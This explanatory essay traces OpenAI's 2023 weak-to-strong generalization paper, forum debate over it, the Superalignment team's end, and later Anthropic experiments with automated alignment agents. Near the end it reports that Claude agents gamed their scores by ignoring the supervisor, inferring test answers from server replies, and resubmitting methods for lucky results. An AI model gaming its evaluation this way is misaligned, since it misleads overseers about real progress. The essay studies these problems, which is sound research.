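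Burns came closest to answering the longest forum comment when the host asked why RLHF would not scale. He described someone who knows nothing about coding and has to give a program a thumbs up or a thumbs down. "How can you tell" which to give, he asked. The commenter had imagined the same situation and concluded that people would stop labelling and try something else. Burns didn't explain why they would keep labelling, and no record was found of an author comparing weak labels with plain instructions.

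Mowshowitz had predicted in December that even a small amount of error in people's labels would teach a model the wrong concept. Burns said the researchers still didn't have a great understanding of whether it would be "a big deal" if people were wrong about 1% of examples. Izmailov said they were still looking for a satisfying method for reward models. But Burns remained optimistic, because he thought they had made a lot of progress in a short time and had many ideas left to try.

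The host promised to send the speakers the remaining questions and try to get answers. He also hoped to have them back in six months with more research, but by then the team no longer existed. Neither written answers nor a second talk was found.

### What Leike had said on the forums before

Five months before the paper, an OpenAI researcher took part in a LessWrong discussion of the team's work. OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, and Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to the forum, asked three questions in the thread about it. He asked whether OpenAI would mainly pursue debate between AIs and related methods. He also asked whether other researchers had lost interest in these methods because of the "obfuscated arguments" problem, in which a dishonest AI makes an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw, or because they preferred to work on ideas the big labs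 were neglecting.

Jan Leike replied to all three in a little over 200 words. He expected scalable oversight to be a large part of the plan but not all of it, and named easy-to-hard generalization as another "core" part. He didn't expect obfuscated arguments to be a serious obstacle in alignment research for a while. He thought Dai had heard so little about debate because language models hadn't been good enough for more interesting experiments, and because most people working on it "don't really post much on LW/AF".

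Dai asked Leike what Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had meant by a comment in the same thread. Leike replied that Christiano wanted people to follow an AI's work closely at each step, while he himself was more interested in getting AI systems to report the problems in each other's work.

These are the only two comments found from Leike in a thread of dozens. A second commenter also thanked him for engaging and asked how the team viewed risks of extreme suffering, but no reply was found. Others asked whose intentions a superintelligent AI would follow. Christiano wrote much more than Leike about Leike's approach, but still wasn't sure whether Leike thought people should judge an AI's actions by letting it act and seeing what happened.

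The July thread shows more engagement than the December ones, but mainly with one person who asked clear, direct questions. Much of the December discussion was arguments and proposals, which are easier for an author to leave unanswered.

A copy of the Alignment Forum page *All of janleike's Comments + Replies* saved in October 2025 lists the two replies to Dai first. The entries are undated but seem to run from newest to oldest, so Leike had apparently not commented there again in more than two years. The list may leave out comments he made only on LessWrong.

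Replies further down bear on two later objections to the weak-to-strong plan. One came from a commenter in the second December thread, who thought an automated alignment researcher would have to solve philosophy. Leike had already said that he was less optimistic about AI helping with philosophy than with technical research, because philosophical work is often much harder to evaluate. He found it easier to imagine an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that people couldn't refute than making false technical claims that were equally persuasive and hard to disprove.

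Dai asked how likely Leike thought the plan was to appear to work on philosophy while fooling people, and what the backup plan was if it clearly failed. No answer was found. In his earlier comment, Leike acknowledged the difficulty that the December commenter raised, but he didn't resolve it.

The other objection, from Mowshowitz, is that judging work isn't easier than doing it. Leike had replied to a similar argument about proposals for aligning AI. He wrote that "we're in pretty big trouble" if people can't judge these proposals more easily than they can produce them, because even a good proposal from a human researcher would be hard to get others to adopt. Dai thought it more likely that people would be too easily convinced by a proposal with hidden flaws. Leike's argument shows why he wanted judging to be easier, but it gives little reason to believe that it is.

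Leike also discussed the team's plans elsewhere that month. Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #21*, wrote that Leike had responded "in excellent fashion" to the discussion of the new team. In a long interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Leike described the work an automated alignment researcher might do (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). Some of it was ordinary engineering, such as running machine learning experiments, and some was deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight.

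### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike announced on 14 May 2024 that they were leaving OpenAI. Three days later, Wired and CNBC reported that the company had dissolved the Superalignment team, less than a year into its four-year plan. Leike wrote on Twitter that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

On 28 May Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic, where his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. A February 2026 copy of his homepage in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike* describes him as leading Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Kirchner also went to Anthropic. Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence in June 2024.

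By the time of the February talk, Izmailov had already moved to working on reasoning at OpenAI, and the host introduced him as a former member of the Superalignment team. Burns, the other author who answered questions that day, was still on the team.

Burns and colleagues presented the paper in a talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, after the team had dissolved. Gao appears to have remained active on the Alignment Forum. Comments there that are probably his discuss technical details of sparse autoencoders, tools for finding meaningful patterns inside a neural network, which he worked on after the weak-to-strong paper. One explains why his team chose a particular design after testing the alternatives.

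None of the paper's twelve authors appears to have commented on its forum threads in 2025 or 2026. Charlie Steiner, who answered "cloud" in January 2025, was not one of the authors.

### Does the dissolution explain the silence?

The authors posted almost no replies in the forum threads from the start. The team didn't dissolve until May 2024, so the dissolution can't explain the lack of replies in December 2023 and was probably not the main cause overall.

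The Superalignment team's dissolution may have had some effect later. If the team had survived, Burns and Izmailov might have come back for a second talk, and someone at OpenAI would have had more reason to notice new questions about the work. But Leike kept working on the subject after leaving OpenAI, and he could have replied to "cloud" from Anthropic.

Workload is one plausible reason for the authors' early silence. OpenAI announced a $10 million grant programme for superalignment research around the time it released the paper, with applications due by 18 February. Burns said in the talk that the team had about 30 people and had received many thousands of applications.

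The authors may also have thought they had said enough about leakage, imitation and the weaknesses of the analogy in the paper, and that any reply would mostly repeat it. This explains the pointer to Appendix G quite well, but not why nobody took up the suggestion of using plain instructions, which the paper doesn't test.

Habit probably mattered more, since Leike had said in July that people working on these methods rarely posted on the two forums. In an earlier comment, he had welcomed criticism of OpenAI's approach but didn't expect his own defence of it to persuade most people there. The authors also had a blog, Twitter, talks and podcasts, which could all reach more people than a thread with four comments.

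Burns and colleagues may also have replied in private. The first page of their paper lists an email address for questions, and no public record would show who used it or what answers they got.

The only private reply on record is in the November 2025 essay, whose author had contacted one of the paper's authors. That person indicated that they hadn't been working on the method because it sometimes doesn't work. The essay doesn't name the person or quote the message, so it's unclear whether "they" meant one researcher or several. The remark comes just after a sentence about the poor results on reward models, a problem Izmailov was still trying to solve in February 2024.

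If the report is accurate, at least one author had moved on because of the results as well as the team's dissolution. The same is not necessarily true of all twelve. Five months after the essay appeared, Leike and Kirchner returned to the same difficulty in Anthropic's 2026 study.

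## Did the discussion change the paper or later research?

There is no documented link between the December 2023 threads and the version of the paper published in 2024, or any later study. A few of the authors' edits match forum readers' complaints, but reviewers, page limits or second thoughts could explain them just as well. The forums' documented influence on the paper came before its release.

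### From the 2023 version to the 2024 one

Burns and colleagues published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024 with the same datasets and percentages as in December 2023, and they appear to have added no experiments. They mostly changed the wording and order, and moved a lot of material to the appendices to save space.

| Subject | December 2023 | July 2024 | Related forum comment |
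|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | "Will likely scale poorly", in the list of findings | "May scale poorly" | The poor reward-model result could be good news |
| Students beating supervisors | It is "not obvious" why this happens | Sentence removed | The result was obvious |
| Image experiment | Main text gives no figures | Main text gives a PGR of about 40% to 60% | Leakage explains much of the result |
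| Replies used to train reward models | Warns of possible leakage | Warning removed | Leakage explains much of the result |
| Alignment plan | A plan the authors "adopt" | "One possible" plan | Automated researchers will have to solve philosophy |
| Plain instructions as a baseline | Tested as short prompts, on pretrained models only | Unchanged | A model finetuned to follow instructions would be a strong baseline |

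The change that most closely matches the discussion is the removal of a sentence that called the main result surprising. Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz had both said the result was predictable. But the authors were shortening the whole paper and may have cut the sentence for length. They also kept the passage in the introduction explaining why a student might imitate its supervisor's errors, so they hadn't come to see the result as inevitable.

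One of the two edits about leakage gives the PGR for the image experiment, which draws attention to the paper's best evidence against the objection. But the other edit, in the 2024 version, removes the earlier warning about leakage from replies written by people or stronger models. Anyone revising the paper to satisfy the commenter who worried about leakage would have kept that warning.

The later version also shortened or cut some of the more general caveats. In 2023, Burns and colleagues listed the setup's advantages and limitations right after describing it, and warned that superhuman models might develop tendencies quite unlike those of current models. The later version omits that warning and discusses the two main limitations only near the end. Its introduction no longer says that the methods are not practical solutions to deploy today, though the results section still calls them proofs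 of concept.

The authors became more cautious about their alignment plan. They now describe the two appendices on research methods and the plan as "necessarily much more speculative than the rest of the paper". They also added the assumption that people will use aligned AI wisely. But they kept the assumption that hard questions about human values can wait, which a forum commenter had challenged, and removed the sentence saying that the assumptions weren't necessarily valid by default.

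In a footnote to the 2023 version, the authors proposed using eight-year-olds as weak supervisors. In the 2024 version, they instead proposed using people to label subjects outside their expertise. This small change resembles the suggestion in Mowshowitz's comments to train a model on string theory without help from string theorists. But the authors didn't need the forum for this idea, since both versions mention sandwiching tests, which work in much the same way.

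### Reviewers and readers of drafts

In the 2024 version, Burns and colleagues thank ICML's anonymous reviewers for their feedback. No public copy of their reports was found, so it is impossible to tell whether the reviewers raised the same points as the forum, or which of the edits they asked for.

People who write on the forums had a chance to influence the paper before anyone discussed it there. Both versions list Ryan Greenblatt and Paul Christiano among the many people acknowledged for comments on earlier drafts. The acknowledgements don't include their suggestions, but some objections like those raised on the forums may have reached the authors this way and ended up in the paper's list of limitations.

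The paper also draws on older Alignment Forum posts. It traces bootstrapping partly to posts by Christiano and by G. S. Worley, and cites a post by Samuel Bowman on sandwiching. The 2024 version cites several papers that the 2023 version didn't, but none of the December threads.

### What later researchers took up

Later papers studied several of the problems forum readers had raised, including pretraining, mistakes that student and supervisor share, and labels that do more harm than good. None of the papers found credits the December threads, though a search of every reference list might find one that does. Later researchers had little need to cite the threads, because Burns and colleagues had described most of these problems themselves.

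A later study that took up a suggestion made only on the forum would be better evidence of influence, but the suggestions most likely to qualify had already appeared in some form in the 2023 paper. The longest comment under Gao's announcement proposed telling a strong model what people want instead of training it on bad labels. Wen and colleagues tested something similar in 2026 by giving a strong model a carefully written prompt and no finetuning. But they used a pretrained model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and Burns and colleagues had already tried short instructions on pretrained models in 2023.

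Ansh Radhakrishnan had suggested comparing weak-to-strong methods directly with scalable oversight. Wen and colleagues made this comparison, saying they considered a wider range of methods than the 2023 paper, "with or without leveraging generalization". The 2023 paper and Jan Leike are more likely sources for the idea than the forum. The paper said its setup could be used to compare the two kinds of method, and Leike, who worked on both studies, had written on his own blog about combining them.

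The paper's influence on the discussion is much easier to see than the reverse. Radhakrishnan's post, Greenblatt's post on measurement tampering and the November 2025 essay all respond to the paper and develop its ideas.

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that only 2 to 20 people work full-time on the approach. It gives Joshua Engels, Nora Belrose and David Baek as examples, none of whom was among the 2023 paper's twelve authors. It lists four papers from the year, including one on whether debate between AIs helps weak-to-strong generalization. The estimate is too wide to show whether interest has grown or shrunk, and it predates the largest recent experiment.

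### Nine copies of Claude

Wen and colleagues thought a shortage of researchers was holding back alignment, and wanted to know whether AI could do some of the work. They chose weak-to-strong generalization as the test because a computer can check whether a new method raises the performance gap recovered (PGR).

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. Both are small enough that each finetuning run took less than two hours. The three tasks were predicting which of two chat replies people would prefer, judging whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and judging whether a program is correct. For each task, some test questions resembled the training data and others came from different or harder sources.

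The human baseline, a PGR of 23% on the chat task, was the best result from four earlier methods that two of the researchers tuned by hand for seven days:

- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about
- drawing answers out of the strong model without any labels
- training the strong model to write criticism that helps the supervisor judge answers.

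The researchers then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own workspace, where it could write code and train models. The copies posted their findings to a shared forum and could reuse one another's code. They had no access to the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a server, which returned a PGR score. They reached their PGR of 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

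The comparison with the two researchers isn't quite fair. If they worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' 800. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Still, the agents cost only about $22 an hour, so giving them more time would be cheap.

The agents needed little direction. Each began with a vague suggestion, such as using tools to look inside the model or giving some training examples more weight than others. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, mostly ways of training a model on its own predictions, but according to Anthropic they still reached almost three times the human score. They did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a quick test of an idea before committing to a long one.

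Several of the agents' methods fit the theories about when students correct their supervisors' mistakes. One used the strong model's representations to find similar examples, and favoured examples whose weak labels agreed with their neighbours' labels. Training on the half that scored best on this and related measures gave a PGR of 75%. Another trained first on the labels the supervisor was most confident about and added the rest later, which gave a PGR of 68%. The researchers could still understand the agents' ideas, and say checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

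### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The researchers tried two of the agents' methods on maths and code, allowing changes only to their settings. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 94% on maths and 47% on code, about twice the human baseline. The other method, which relied on the strong model's unaided answers, helped only on maths.

In its announcement, Anthropic says the agents' most effective method brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. But in their technical report, Wen and colleagues say the method tested was the one that had reached 78% on the chat task. If the technical report is right, the researchers never tried the 97% method on the larger model, so the result doesn't show that it would fail there. They do think, though, that their agents tend to find tricks that suit particular models and datasets.

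The agents also gamed the score, sometimes by ignoring the supervisor or working out test answers from the server's replies. On the coding task, some wrote and ran tests for the programs to get the right answers without using either model. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

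Because maths and code were easy to exploit, the researchers had the agents search for methods only on the chat task. Even without cheating, the agents could have picked methods that happened to suit the chat test questions, since they could check their scores any number of times. The 97% is therefore probably a little too high. The 94% score on maths suggests that luck doesn't explain most of that result, at least for that method.

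### What a high PGR assumes

Anthropic says the weak model stands in for humans. An agent that raises PGR has found a better way to learn from one small model's labels. That method can help people supervise superhuman AI only if human mistakes are similar enough to the small model's for it to correct them too. Forum readers doubted this similarity in 2023, and the experiment doesn't test it.

The doubt becomes more serious in a long search for high scores, because the more methods the agents try, the more likely they are to find one that scores well mainly by exploiting a quirk of the small model. Suppose one method closes 40% of the gap in a way that would also work with human labels, and another 10% through the quirk. A second method closes 15% in the useful way and 60% through the quirk. The agents would prefer the second method because its PGR is 75% rather than 50%, though it would be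 much less useful to people.

Testing the methods on other tasks helps only if those tasks lack the quirk that the methods may rely on. The maths and code tests also used small models as supervisors, so a method that relied on how small models make mistakes could do well on all three tasks.

Researchers also need correct answers to calculate PGR. Wen and colleagues hope that methods that work on many tasks with known answers could later train AI to judge work that is harder to grade. Anthropic's example is judging how well Claude plans research projects. Nobody could calculate a PGR for that, so developers would have to trust that the methods still worked.

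Leike acknowledges this difficulty in his essay *Alignment is not solved*. He lists weak-to-strong generalization among the areas where researchers can now measure progress, in this case with PGR. But he expects that once people no longer understand what models are doing, alignment work will feel like improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He says Anthropic's researchers spent much of 2025 on hard, vaguely defined tasks but made little progress on them.

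Leike's plan also seems to depend less on the analogy now. The 2023 paper predicted that the first automated alignment researcher would be superhuman in important ways, so people would have to supervise work they couldn't fully judge. In the essay, Leike aims for one that is only about as good as people at alignment research, and he expects that people can read and understand its work. That researcher would still have to work out how to align superhuman systems. The longest forum comment had likewise suggested that people should avoid labelling things they don't understand, but there is no sign that Leike got the idea from it.

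A reader of the essay also pointed out that human scientists catch one another's mistakes partly because different groups make different ones, but copies of the same AI may all make the same mistake. The reader added that even well-defined research involves subtle judgements throughout, such as which results to plot, so people can't check them all separately. The nine copies of Claude did converge on similar ideas when they had no separate starting points. This supports part of the reader's concern, though sharing ideas is less dangerous than sharing mistakes.

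### Reactions and a follow-up

No discussion of the experiment was found on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, so it is unclear whether the people who questioned the analogy in 2023 would also question this use of it. The news site The Decoder emphasised that the gains had vanished on Anthropic's production model.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more interested in what the experiment implied about automated research. In his newsletter, Import AI (2026), he asked when machines would be able to propose good research directions themselves. He considered proposing directions the only meaningful role people had played in the work. Anthropic ran the experiment, so Clark isn't a neutral judge of its importance.

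In August 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), in which teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents were scored with a measure similar to PGR, the share of the gap they closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result on public tests. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a model's work is scored).

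Because of the earlier cheating, the researchers hid the test questions and had another AI read the code before any training began. They also kept one test for each kind of behaviour secret from the agents, and the top-scoring methods improved on the untrained model on all ten of these tests. The researchers still caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents, for example, resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

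Chen and colleagues also addressed Clark's question. They collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours but couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. On average, the agents' results surpassed those of the best human idea after about six hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, so they didn't need people to choose the direction, at least on these problems.

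The August study uses a public test to measure whether each method worked, so it doesn't need a small model to stand in for people. This avoids the analogy the forum disputed, but it limits the study to problems that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues contrast these problems with scalable oversight, which they describe as hard to supervise.
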